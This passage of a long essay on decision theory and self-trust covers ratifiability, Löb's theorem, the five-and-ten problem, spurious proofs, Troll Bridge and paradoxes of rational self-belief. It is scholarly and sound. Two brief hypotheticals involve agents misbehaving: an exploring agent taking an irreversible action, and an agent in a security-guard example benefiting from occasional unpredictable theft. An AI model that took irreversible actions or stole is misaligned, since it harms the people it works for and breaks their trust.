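These are equal when r₂ = r₁ + 0.1. So the contradiction disappears, but r₁ can be anything from 0 to 0.9, and Adam's expected earnings depend on it. Each option is worth $110 if r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 0.1, but $20 if r₁ = 0.9 and r₂ = 1. The rules don't favour any of these solutions.

A judge that always called exactly one option optimal would leave only one solution. The two probabilities would add up to 1, so r₁ = 0.45 and r₂ = 0.55, and each option would be worth $65.

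All of these solutions require the judge to make mistakes. If two options tie, both are optimal, so a judge that made no mistakes would always call both optimal. But then neither would earn the bonus, and they wouldn't tie. In the most accurate solution, the judge is always right about S2, but 10% of the time it wrongly denies that S1 is optimal.

A reflective oracle doesn't have this problem because "yes" guarantees only that the probability is at least p, and "no" guarantees only that it is at most p. Both answers are true when the probability is exactly p. But Mr. Z. promised to pay only for a choice that isn't optimal, so he breaks his promise whenever he pays for a tied option. A random judge can make the game consistent only by changing the rules Adam was offered.

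Random verdicts don't help on the belief-relative reading. If Adam believes that the options tie, neither choice is irrational by his beliefs. So if Mr. Z. judges correctly, he pays no bonus, and S2 is better by $10.

### Must a rational agent avoid regret?

Even where mixing gives a ratifiable choice, philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent needs one. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes Piaf's maxim, named after the singer Edith Piaf, that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. An unratifiable choice violates this maxim because the agent can predict that it will prefer another option as soon as it has decided.

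*A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer 2015) examines attempts by Arntzenius and David Wallace to avoid such regret with mixed decisions. One of its examples resembles the mean demon with a bonus. A game-show host, who is an extremely reliable predictor, has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he expects the contestant not to open, and opening box A earns an extra $10. If the contestant's credence that the money is in A is p, then A is worth 100p + 10 and B is worth 100(1 − p). Both are worth $55 when p = 0.45. So a contestant who opens A with probability 0.55, and has credence 0.55 that the money is in B, has no reason to change her mind.

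She averages $55 if the host knows only her probabilities and places the money at random to match them. If he foresees which box she will open, he always puts the money in the other one. She then averages only 0.55 × 10 = $5.50, and would have done better to open A and take the $10.

Plommer argues that Arntzenius systematically, and Wallace in one case, make the mistake of valuing a mixed decision by averaging the values of the single options. Averaging is legitimate only if the random selection is independent of the facts that determine the payoffs. Plommer illustrates the error with a bet about two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are either both cats or both dogs, with equal probability. A friend proposes a $100 bet on Tim's species. If Tom is a cat, you must bet that Tim is a dog, and if Tom is a dog, you must bet that Tim is a cat. Either bet is fair by itself, so their average value is $0,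 but under the friend's rule you are certain to lose $100.

Joyce thinks mixing can fail even when the randomness *is* independent. Suppose the woman who may have a brain lesion uses a random device that makes her shoot the tyrant with probability p. Choosing to use it gives her no evidence about the lesion, so her credence that she has it stays at 0.3. Shooting is still worth 4 and refraining is worth 0, so the device is worth 4p. This is less than 4 unless p = 1, so she would rather shoot outright. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, the coin helps because it changes where the man should expect Death to be.

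Mixed choices may also be unavailable or carry a penalty. Harper considers such cases pathological and thinks a decision rule needn't cover them. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* replies that some choices still seem rational in these cases, so a complete rule should identify them. This seems right, since an opponent who can predict an agent may also be able to punish it for randomising.

Joyce's alternative uses probabilities without randomising. He adopts Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which the agent repeatedly updates its credences about what it will do. At each stage, it multiplies its credence in each option by that option's expected utility, then divides by the average expected utility, weighted by its current credences. This raises its credence in options that are better than average, and deliberation ends when the credences stop changing.

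In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent with credence q that it will take a₀ replaces q with 1/(3 − 2q). Its credence approaches 0.5 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. Starting from 0.8, for example, it falls to about 0.71, then 0.64, then 0.58. At 0.5 the options tie, so the agent can assume its own decision is optimal without contradiction.

Joyce holds that an agent in this kind of equilibrium may pick any option that still has a positive probability. The probabilities measure how strongly the agent is drawn to each option, and it doesn't have to choose at random to match them. This means giving up Piaf's maxim, because if the woman picks shooting, she can foresee that refraining will then look better to her on the original statistics. Plommer tentatively accepts Joyce's proposal anyway.

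The result of deliberation can also depend on where it starts. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes Skyrms's analysis of an evidential agent in Newcomb's problem. As this agent becomes surer of what it will do, its choice gives it less additional evidence about the opaque box. If it starts out nearly certain to take both boxes, it ends up taking both. If it starts out evenly divided, it leans more and more towards taking one box, but stops short of certainty at the point where the remaining evidence just makes up for the $1,000 it would give up. Huttegger develops other models in which evidential agents agree with causal ones more often.

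A deterministic agent that picks from an equilibrium can end up with the worse option. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, such an agent values both options at 0.5 when its deliberation ends, but a₀ will yield 0.5 and a₁ will certainly yield 0. If the agent is also logically omniscient and knows its own program, it can't reach the equilibrium. It already knows which option its program chooses, so it can't have a credence of 0.5, and the original contradiction returns.

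## Can assuming one's own optimality justify a bad choice?

In most of the puzzles so far, an agent that expects to choose one option finds a reason to choose another. But expecting to choose an option can also make it look best even when a better one is available. The agent then finds no contradiction, so it has no reason to reconsider.

### The Rational Man

In Gaifman's Rational Man, Mr. Z. makes Adam the same offer as before, except that he pays the $100 for a *rational* choice. If "rational" means "optimal in fact", the four ways of labelling the options give these payoffs, calculated from Gaifman's figures:

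| Labelling | S1 pays | S2 pays | Optimal at these payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both optimal | $110 | $120 | Only S2 |
| Only S1 optimal | $110 | $20 | Only S1 |
| Only S2 optimal | $10 | $120 | Only S2 |
| Neither optimal | $10 | $20 | Only S2 |

This time two labellings are consistent, "only S1" and "only S2". The belief-relative reading gives the same result. If Adam believes S1 is better, taking it is rational and pays $110, so his belief is correct. The same goes for S2.

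Gaifman's view that Adam should take both boxes depends on Adam not counting the bonus among his reasons. If he does count it, he can settle on S1 and get $10 less than he could have had. The loss would be much larger if the two boxes held $100 in all. The belief that S1 is optimal would still confirm itself, because S1 would pay $110 and S2 $100, but Adam would miss the $200 that S2 pays when it is optimal.

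Self-trust helps Adam as long as he is undecided. He assumes that whichever option he takes will be optimal, so he expects the bonus either way, and S2 is better by $10. But if he is certain that he will take S1, he can infer from self-trust that S1 is optimal. S2 would then be suboptimal and pay only $20, so he sees no reason to switch.

Someone else can exploit this. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out that a predictor can control an agent by choosing which of several self-consistent predictions to share. Mr. Z. could announce that S1 is the rational choice. Adam, who trusts him completely, would then take S1, making the announcement true and leaving Mr. Z. with the other $10.

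### Löb's theorem

Adam may believe that S1 is optimal, but nothing forces him to. In a formal system, a similar step can be compulsory. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can express claims about computer programs and about its own proofs. If □P stands for "P is provable in Peano arithmetic", Löb's theorem is:

If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

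By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves □P → P only when it already proves P, even though whatever it proves ought to be true. For example, if it is consistent, it can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and therefore can't prove its own consistency.

The standard proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose Peano arithmetic proves □P → P.

1. If S is provable, then "S is provable" is itself provable, because Peano arithmetic can check its own proofs.
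2. Together, S and "S is provable" imply P. So if S is provable, P is provable too, and Peano arithmetic can prove this.
3. By assumption, it also proves that if P is provable, then P. It therefore proves "if S is provable, then P".
4. But that is equivalent to S, so Peano arithmetic has proved S.
5. It can therefore prove that S is provable, and by step 3 it proves P.

Löb's theorem shows that the sentence "this sentence is provable", which is similar to the truth-teller, is provable. We can prove that if the sentence is provable, then it is true, and by the theorem that is enough to make it provable.

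*On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short and tentative forum post, extends the idea to agents that can predict themselves. People who think they are competent may work at improving and become competent, while people who think they are incompetent may not bother. Each belief is self-fulfilling, and the post recommends choosing the most effective one. The comparison with Löb's theorem is loose, since people don't believe everything that would be true if they believed it. The advice is also hard to follow for someone who already holds a bad belief. Once Adam is certain he will take S1, he thinks S2 would pay $20, not $120.

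### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that makes this choice by searching for proofs. The program knows its own code and the code of its "universe", which pays 5 if the agent takes the $5 and 10 if it takes the $10. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form

"if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y".

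If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

The agent always takes the $5 if the search is long enough, even though this procedure looks safe. Let P be the statement with x = 5 and y = 0.

- Suppose P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.
- It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
- It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is an "if … then" statement with a false first part, which makes it true.
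- So if P is provable, P is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this from the code, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves P.

The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that it would get nothing if it took the $10. That statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, because the proof contains no mistake.

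The first step derives the program's choice from what the program can prove about the values of its options. An agent that uses the self-trust assumption backward reasons in a similar way, but the program has no axiom that its choices are optimal.

The rule in this example is asymmetric, because only a proof in favour of the $5 affects the choice. An agent with a symmetric rule could accept any proof that gives a value for each option, and then take the better one. If it looked for short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the true values are easy to prove. But if the universe's code were harder to analyse, the shortest proof might be spurious.

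*What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more thorough repair. Another post there, *Controlling Constant Programs*, attributes it to Vladimir Slepnev. The agent collects every statement of the form "if I take this action, I get this much" that it can prove within a fixed proof length, then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. A spurious proof that the $10 yields 0 does no harm, because the agent also finds the easy proof that it yields 10.

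Spuriously *high* values would be worse, but they can't affect the agent's choice if arithmetic is consistent. If the agent proved that taking the $5 yielded a million, it would take the $5 and get 5, so a false statement would be provable in arithmetic.

The drawback of this repair is that the agent depends on proofs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) discusses an idealised version that can always tell whether a proof exists, which no actual computer can do. Even this version finds the best option only if there is a proof of how well that option turns out, so random outcomes are a problem.

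### Options the agent is certain not to take

The weak point in the five-and-ten problem is the value of the $10 to an agent that is certain not to take it. On the logical reading of "if … then", every statement about what the agent gets if it takes the $10 is true. Conditional probability doesn't help either. If A is "the agent takes the $10" and B is "the agent gets $10", then

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A) = 0/0,

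which is undefined. An evidential agent therefore has no value for the option at all.

An option that an agent won't take can also look better than it is. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", in a setting where High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that this program doesn't output Med, and therefore also that "if it outputs Med, the result is 3". Their proof-searching algorithm may therefore name Med as the program's best option. The algorithm doesn't make this mistake about itself, because it would then output an option that it had proved it wouldn't output.

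Checking an agent's beliefs against the facts may not reveal the error. One comment on Slepnev's post describes a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. An agent is 99% confident that action 1 would yield 1 and that action 2 would yield 5, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. On the logical reading, both beliefs are true because the agent doesn't take action 1, so it would score well on accuracy.

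People seem to avoid this problem without much trouble. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that someone who knows they will take the $10 might have an absurd idea of what taking the $5 would mean, such as "I'd have to be blind!" This is harmless because they still think the $5 is worse. An equally absurd idea about the $10 would keep an agent that was certain it would take the $5 from taking the $10.

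An agent can't be sure that its hardware will work, and many people propose this slight uncertainty as the solution. It ensures that the conditional probability exists, but not that it is sensible. Demski and Garrabrant, as well as Soares and Fallenstein, describe an agent that would take its better option only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose left is worth 5, right is worth 10 and the damage would subtract 20. Given that the agent goes right, it should expect 10 − 20 = −10, so it goes left.

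The mistake is to count the damage against going right, when the damage would cause the agent to go right, not result from it. A causal agent can avoid this mistake. But Soares and Fallenstein object that causal decision theory needs a model in which the agent's action is a single item that one can change without changing its causes. It isn't obvious how to build this model for an agent made of transistors, whose action results from many small physical events.

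### Can "I maximise utility" be an axiom?

Commenters on Slepnev's post discussed whether an agent's axioms could state that it maximises utility. One proposed three axioms for Newcomb's problem, where A is the agent's action (A = 1 for taking both boxes, A = 2 for taking one) and W is its payoff.

1. A = 1 or A = 2.
2. Either A = 1 and W = 1,000, or A = 2 and W = 1,000,000.
3. For all actions a and b and payoffs v and w: if (A = a → W = v) and (A = b → W = w) and v > w, then A ≠ b.

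Axiom 3 is meant to express that the agent maximises utility. From axiom 2, the agent can prove that taking both boxes yields 1,000 and that taking one yields 1,000,000. By axiom 3 it doesn't take both, so by axiom 1 it takes one.

Vladimir Nesov replied that the same axioms lead to a contradiction. If A = 2, then "A = 1" is false, so "A = 1 → W = 1,000,000,000" is true. A billion is more than a million, so by axiom 3 the agent doesn't take one box after all.

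This difficulty extends well beyond Newcomb's problem. On the logical reading, any option an agent doesn't take has every possible payoff, including ones higher than the agent gets. Axiom 3 is therefore false whenever there are at least two options, even if they are a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The self-trust assumption itself avoids this result as long as EU(b) is a single number for each option, whether or not the agent takes it.

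The commenter didn't see why an agent couldn't know that it maximises utility. Nesov answered that it can know that, but can't use this knowledge to work out how outcomes depend on its decision. The rule that turns arguments into actions should stay outside the theory in which the agent looks for arguments. People who study the agent can still use the rule to check whether it is doing well.

This is close to the acyclicity principle. But leaving out the axiom may not be enough, because the five-and-ten agent has no such axiom and can still read its decision rule in its own code.

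The commenter also tried axioms about all possible agents. Under these axioms, any agent that takes one box receives a million, and any agent that takes both receives a thousand. The agent works out which possible agent receives the most and copies its decision. This avoids false suppositions, because for each option there is a possible agent that takes it. But the axioms assume that the payoff depends only on the action, and the agent is supposed to find that out for itself. In Adam's case, the payoff also depends on whether the action is rational.

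### Keeping every option open

Another repair is to keep the agent from being certain of its choice. Under the *chicken rule*, an agent that proves it won't take some option immediately takes it. If the five-and-ten agent proved that it wouldn't take the $10, it would take the $10 and the proof would be wrong, so a consistent system contains no such proof. The rule makes the agent contrary, as in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, but a consistent agent never has to act on it.

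In the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), by abramdemski and Garrabrant, Garrabrant says that an agent with this rule will, given enough time, prove the correct value of each bill. But the rule suits agents that deduce every consequence of what they have proved. A less thorough agent might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the $5". Then the rule would not apply, and the spurious argument could still succeed.

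With *epsilon-exploration*, the agent actually takes each option occasionally, with a small probability ε. In the same discussion, the commenter Gurkenglas explained why this breaks the spurious proof. Suppose the agent has proved that the $10 yields nothing, so it takes the $5 except when it explores. If that were true, it would average 5 − 5ε, but it averages 5 + 5ε because the $10 pays 10. Proving the spurious claim no longer makes it true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

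Exploration costs little in the five-and-ten problem. An agent that knows the correct values but explores 1% of the time, by picking a bill at random, averages $9.975. But Garrabrant points out that an agent that keeps exploring will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. It could instead learn from simulated worlds in which it explores, but that works only if nobody rewards or punishes it in one world for what it does in another.

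Garrabrant also describes a version in which the agent has a twin that runs the same code and faces the same choice, and both get nothing if they choose differently. By Löb's theorem, the agent might prove that its twin takes the $5, which would make the $10 worthless. Gurkenglas replied that the twin explores too, so the agent can't prove what the twin will choose. This seems right if the two explore independently, but then they sometimes choose differently and get nothing. This happens about 2% of the time if each takes the $5 with probability 0.01.

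Taking an option unpredictably may also have different results from taking it routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's code. Stealing might benefit the agent as a rare, random act, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may not think an anomaly deserves punishment. If the agent learned from this that stealing is beneficial and planned to steal, it would not get the job.

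### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, whose results he credits to Sam Eisenstat, presents a problem for agents that use the chicken rule or exploration. An agent can cross a bridge or go through a stream. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a "dumb reason", such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, taking the stream 0, and being on the bridge when it explodes −10. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a similar problem without the troll, in which one action is worth 5 and the other is worth 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't.

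In the first version of the story, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent searches for proofs as Slepnev's agent does, and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It can reason as follows:

- Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10, and I cross anyway.
- I can only have crossed because I also proved that crossing leads to 10 or to 0.
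- Arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for crossing, which implies that I don't cross. But I do cross, and arithmetic can prove that too by following my code. So arithmetic is inconsistent.
- The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.

So if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, "crossing leads to −10" is then provable without the supposition, so the agent does not cross the bridge.

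Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would explode, when it should be unsure. It reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the choice not to cross, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

A reader of the post argued that the agent's reasoning is sane, because crossing would mean it had proved that crossing was a good idea, and therefore that its own logic was consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. Demski replied with an analogy from chess. Suppose a player refuses to sacrifice the queen because only a bad player would do it, and a bad player would bungle the moves that follow. The player has rejected the move without working out where it leads. To judge it, the player must assume that they will continue to play normally.

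The reader's defence is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, but it fails for one that can take risks. In Demski's second version, the agent assigns probabilities and knows every logical truth. If it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses, as the chicken rule requires. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected utility, staying off the bridge if the two are tied. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

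Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10. The agent's expected utility for crossing is then −10, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the bridge would explode. The claim's provability again implies the claim, so by Löb's theorem the claim is provable. An agent that was 99% confident of crossing safely should value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, but this agent values it at −10. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion had a utility of −0.000001, because it treats the explosion as certain.

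Demski compares the agent's reasoning to evidential reasoning. The agent evaluates crossing by adding "I cross" to what it knows, as if it had observed itself crossing, and takes crossing as a sign that its logic has failed. The woman who might have a brain lesion likewise treats shooting as a sign of the lesion. But her inference is based on statistics, while the agent at the bridge has no evidence of a fault apart from the circular proof.

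Forced exploration doesn't help, because the troll also treats randomness as a dumb reason to cross. If crossing is provably bad, the agent crosses only when it explores or applies the chicken rule, and the troll punishes both. Demski adds, without giving the proof, that an agent using logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that haven't yet been proved, might cross safely for a long time but would eventually find the circular proof and stop crossing.

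A trial-and-error learner that doesn't reason about proofs can do better. It may never learn to cross if the bridge explodes every time it explores. But if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good, it crosses and collects 10 each time. The logical agents reach the same bad conclusion whatever their initial expectations.

Demski argues that a different tie-breaking rule would not protect the logical agents, because the troll can adapt. If the agent crosses in a tie, the troll counts a tie as a dumb reason to cross, and the proof works as before. He calls the result a catch-22 because the agent needs the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem, but the rule makes it vulnerable to the troll.

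In a later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes giving up the search for one correct way to evaluate untaken options. He treats an agent's beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently as subjective, like its credences, with only a few rules of coherence to limit them. Because the agent's choice depends on what it thinks *would* happen if it crossed, proving that crossing implies an explosion doesn't force it to conclude that it won't cross, and the circular proof fails at that step.

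This freedom also allows bad beliefs. An agent that takes the $5 and thinks the $10 would have been worth nothing never observes anything that contradicts its belief. Requiring the agent to be right about the option it takes would not solve this, because it is right about the $5. Ruling out this agent as irrational would require a coherence rule that also covers options the agent never takes.

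## Can it be rational to be certain of one's own rationality?

The agent that wrongly thinks the $10 is worthless chooses correctly given its beliefs. Its error is in those beliefs, so whether an agent should trust its choices depends partly on whether it should trust its beliefs. Philosophers disagree about whether this trust is a requirement of rationality, an ideal that real agents fall short of, or a mistake.

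### Deferring to the rational credence

A person can defer to an expert without knowing what the expert thinks. *Epistemic Self-Respect* (Christensen, 2007) gives the example of a weather forecaster. Someone who treats the forecaster as an expert on rain should have a credence of 0.7 in rain, given that the forecaster's credence is 0.7, and likewise for any other number.

A rational reflection principle treats the ideally rational credence as such an expert. If Cr(A) is the rational credence in a claim A, and Cr(A | B) is the rational credence in A given B, the principle is:

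Cr(A | Cr(A) = r) = r.

Many philosophers reject the principle that one's credence should match what one takes to be the rational credence, though it looks like a truism. Schechter's *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* explains a difficulty that Adam Elga noticed. Suppose someone learns that 0.7 was the rational credence in rain before this news arrived. The news is itself evidence, so it may move the rational credence away from 0.7.

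The difficulty disappears when r is 0, because no news that had some probability beforehand can raise a credence of 0. Schechter therefore uses a much weaker principle, which in standard probability theory is equivalent to the case r = 0:

Cr(A and Cr(A) = 0) = 0.

It is never rational to give any credence to "it is raining, and the rational credence in rain is 0". As in Moore's puzzle about the finch, the claim might be true, but nobody could sensibly accept it.

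### Schechter's paradox

Let L be the sentence "the rational credence in L is 0". L is then equivalent to Cr(L) = 0, and the weak principle leads to a contradiction:

1. Putting L in place of A in the principle gives Cr(L and Cr(L) = 0) = 0.
2. Since Cr(L) = 0 is equivalent to L, it follows that Cr(L and L) = 0.
3. "L and L" is equivalent to L, so Cr(L) = 0.
4. But Cr(L) = 0 is equivalent to L, so L is true.
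5. Steps 1 to 4 prove L. The rational credence in a proven claim is not 0, so Cr(L) ≠ 0, which contradicts step 3.

Schechter's argument uses only simple logical principles about "and", so rejecting the assumption that every sentence is either true or false doesn't block any of its steps. The usual argument about the liar sentence, by contrast, considers separately the case where the sentence is true and the case where it is false.

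A similar paradox concerns certainty. It seems irrational to be certain of "A, but the rational credence in A is not 1". If L is the sentence "the rational credence in L is not 1", this principle implies that the rational credence in L is not 1. That proves L, so the rational credence in L should be 1 after all.

Schechter considers five responses and finds a problem with each. Rejecting the weak principle may be the best, but he thinks that would mean giving up the search for any acceptable principle of this kind. Accepting the contradiction doesn't help with another version of the paradox, which concludes that a credence of 1 in any claim is rational. Denying that "L and L" is equivalent to L means rejecting one of the most compelling principles of logic.

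The other two responses resemble Gaifman's treatment of Adam. One is to hold that L has no rational credence, so the principle doesn't apply to it, much as Gaifman holds that Mr. Z.'s promise describes no condition that Adam can use. The drawback of this response is that L seems meaningful. The other is to arrange rational credences in levels, so that a credence at one level never applies to claims about credences at the same level or above. No single rational credence function then covers the whole language.

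The paradox doesn't require anyone to be certain of being rational. Weakening self-trust doesn't guarantee consistency, because even refusing to accept A together with the claim that A deserves no credence leads to trouble.

### Koons's doxastic paradoxes

In 1990 Koons published two "doxastic" paradoxes (paradoxes about belief) that contain no self-referential sentence, so the problem with L may not be that it refers to itself. As Raleigh describes them, the subject has extremely strong evidence that some claim p is true if and only if she cannot justifiably believe it.

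For example, suppose a completely reliable host puts a coin in a box if and only if his guest cannot justifiably believe that it is there, and the guest knows this. If she could justifiably believe that the coin was there, the host would have left the box empty, and she could work this out. So it seems that she cannot justifiably believe it. But then the coin is in the box, and she has just found a good argument for believing that it is. The sentence "the coin is in the box" doesn't mention belief or itself; the circularity comes from the host's rule, as it comes from Mr. Z.'s promise in Adam's case.

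In the introduction to his 1992 book, Koons compares his version of the bonus offer with Alfred Tarski's proof about truth. Tarski showed that a theory is inconsistent if it implies every instance of the schema "'A' is true if and only if A". The comparison suggests that "rational" and "justified" lead to the same problem as "true", whatever sentences or offers they appear in.

Under Koons's context-sensitive solution, the guest would have no justification of the kind that the host's rule refers to, but she would gain one of a later kind by reasoning about the rule. She could then believe that the coin is there without contradiction. A belief that all one's choices are rational would likewise have to use different senses of "rational" at different stages of one's reasoning, because no single sense would cover them all.

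### Anti-expertise

The guest could also avoid the paradox by refusing to believe that the host's rule applies to her. Roy Sorensen recommends the same kind of response to a closely related problem, *anti-expertise*. An anti-expert on a subject has wrong beliefs about it and, in the most extreme case, believes a claim if and only if it is false.

Raleigh discusses an example derived from Earl Conee. A neurologist knows of a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when their brains are not in that state. Someone puts the device on her head and switches it on. If she believes her brain is in that state, she can infer that it isn't, and if she doesn't believe it, she can infer that it is.

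Conee thinks she may suspend judgement and not draw the second inference. Sorensen objects that only a low standard of rationality would let her ignore such an obvious consequence of her beliefs, and that an ideally attentive thinker would draw it automatically. He concludes that she should deny that the device works on her, however good its record. For Sorensen, "I am an anti-expert about this" is like "it is raining and I don't believe that it is". It may be true, but no empirical evidence could make it rational for her to believe it.

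Raleigh answers with the judgement "I am not in this total mental state", where the state includes the judgement itself. If a person makes this judgement, it is false. If she doesn't, what she would have judged is true, because she isn't in the state she would have been in. She can work this out by reflection alone, so the example is a good objection to Sorensen's remedy. It also makes Conee's advice look better, since declining to form the judgement seems to be the only sensible option.

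In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) extend the problem to less extreme cases. They distinguish an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to be wrong. A compass that points in random directions is unreliable and should be ignored, while one that always points south is anti-reliable and should be read in reverse.

The same applies to opinions. In an example that Christensen quotes, a geologist checks the record of a Professor Z and concludes that Z's beliefs about geology are highly inaccurate. She then discovers that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga say that she should change those beliefs so that she is no longer an anti-expert. Her belief that she is an anti-expert is unstable, because responding to it properly makes it false.

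Egan and Elga prove limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably think they are. They measure inaccuracy by the Brier score, which for a single claim is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose an agent knows that its credence in a claim is 0.8. Its score will be 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false, so it expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. For a credence of c, the expected score is c(1 − c), which is never more than 0.25. An agent with no opinions, which gives every claim a credence of 0.5, would score exactly 0.25. So a coherent agent that knows its own credences can never expect to do worse than that.

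This limit is much weaker than the self-trust assumption. The agent with a credence of 0.8 still thinks it has a 20% chance of leaning the wrong way.

### Christensen's case against certainty

The proof assumes that a rational agent is certain of what its own credences are. Christensen rejects this because agents can clearly be wrong about their credences, and even an ideally rational agent would need evidence that it hadn't made such a mistake. That evidence might be excellent, but it would hardly justify absolute certainty. The same is true of the agent's belief that it is ideally rational. On this view, an agent that is certain of its own rationality is overconfident, and therefore not ideally rational.

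Christensen uses the same point against a reflection principle for one's own credences, p(A | p(A) = n) = n, where p(A) is the agent's actual credence in A. He reports that several philosophers accept the principle and that Koons calls a version of it virtually undeniable. In his counterexample, psychologists tell a person that he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. Millions of people may have this credence, so even given that he has it, his chance of being the Messiah is surely below one in a million, and he should therefore violate the principle.

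The violation is harmless because he doubts that he has the credence in question. Christensen's next example shows what happens without this doubt. Suppose a man's credence that tomorrow will be sunny is 0.8, and he is 90% sure that it is 0.8. He also suspects himself of optimism, so he thinks that, given this credence, the probability of sun is only 0.6. To be coherent, his credence in sun would have to be between 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.64. It is 0.8, so he has failed to correct for a bias he recognises.

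Christensen concludes that agents must respect their credences only to the extent that they are confident and correct about what those credences are. He thinks Egan and Elga's essential insight survives in this form. His conclusion seems right, and it explains why logically omniscient agents that know their own beliefs have so much trouble with Mr. Z, since they cannot resort to self-doubt.

Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, objects that real people can become more rational by thinking of themselves as anti-experts. For example, a driver who knows that her first impression of left and right is usually wrong can turn the other way. Egan and Elga could reply that her considered belief is then no longer wrong. But a person who can't immediately give up a bad belief may have to admit for a while that it is probably false.

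### A self-confident decision rule

If even ideal agents can be unsure of their own credences, a decision rule has to work for agents who are unsure. Isaacs and Levinstein's *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* proposes a "self-confident" rule. An agent's decision situation consists of its credences, its utilities and its available options. The ordinary rule counts every possibility to which the agent gives some credence, including those in which its decision situation differs from its actual one. The self-confident rule excludes those possibilities, so the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility *conditional on its actual decision situation*. The agent doesn't need to know what that situation is, because the rule depends on the agent's actual credences, not on its beliefs about them.

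In their example, Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 ("high") or 0.4 ("low"), and she thinks the two equally likely. Her credences in the four possibilities depend on which it is:

| Jane's actual credence in rain | Rain, high | Rain, low | Dry, high | Dry, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

She can buy either or both of two bets for 25 cents each. Bet 1 pays $1 if it rains and her credence is low. Bet 2 pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is high.

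If her credence is high, then by the ordinary rule Bet 1 is worth 30 cents and Bet 2 is worth 20 cents, so she buys only Bet 1. But Bet 1 pays only if her credence is low, so she loses her 25 cents. If her credence is low, she buys only Bet 2, which pays only if her credence is high. So she loses 25 cents whatever her credence and whatever the weather.

The self-confident rule reverses her choices. If her credence is high, Bet 1 is worth nothing conditional on that fact, and Bet 2 is worth 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, or 40 cents. She buys Bet 2 and gains 15 cents on average. If her credence is low, she buys Bet 1 and gains the same amount on average.

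Isaacs and Levinstein support the rule with a theorem of I. J. Good's, usually read as showing that free information is worth having. When options and states are independent, the agent's actual credences imply that it will do at least as well, on average, by using its credences conditional on the truth about its decision situation, even if it never learns that truth.

Christensen gives a reason not to take guaranteed losses like Jane's as proof of irrationality. He argues that a bookmaker who profits from an agent's uncertainty about its own credences is exploiting a fact the agent doesn't know. The thesis *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* similarly treats violations of a reflection principle as self-doubt rather than incoherence. But Christensen's bookmaker has to know the agent's credences to decide which bets to offer, whereas anyone could sell Jane her two bets knowing nothing about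 her. Her losses are therefore better evidence against the ordinary rule, even if they don't show that she is incoherent.

A more serious objection is that an agent can't consciously follow the rule. A self-confident agent would bet its life for a nickel that its decision situation is exactly what it is, and it might expect to die. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that an agent that doesn't know its own credences can't consciously follow the ordinary rule either. They also argue that someone designing a robot that can't be certain of its own credences should give it the self-confident rule. The rule makes more sense as advice to a designer than to the agent, which may have no idea why it is betting.

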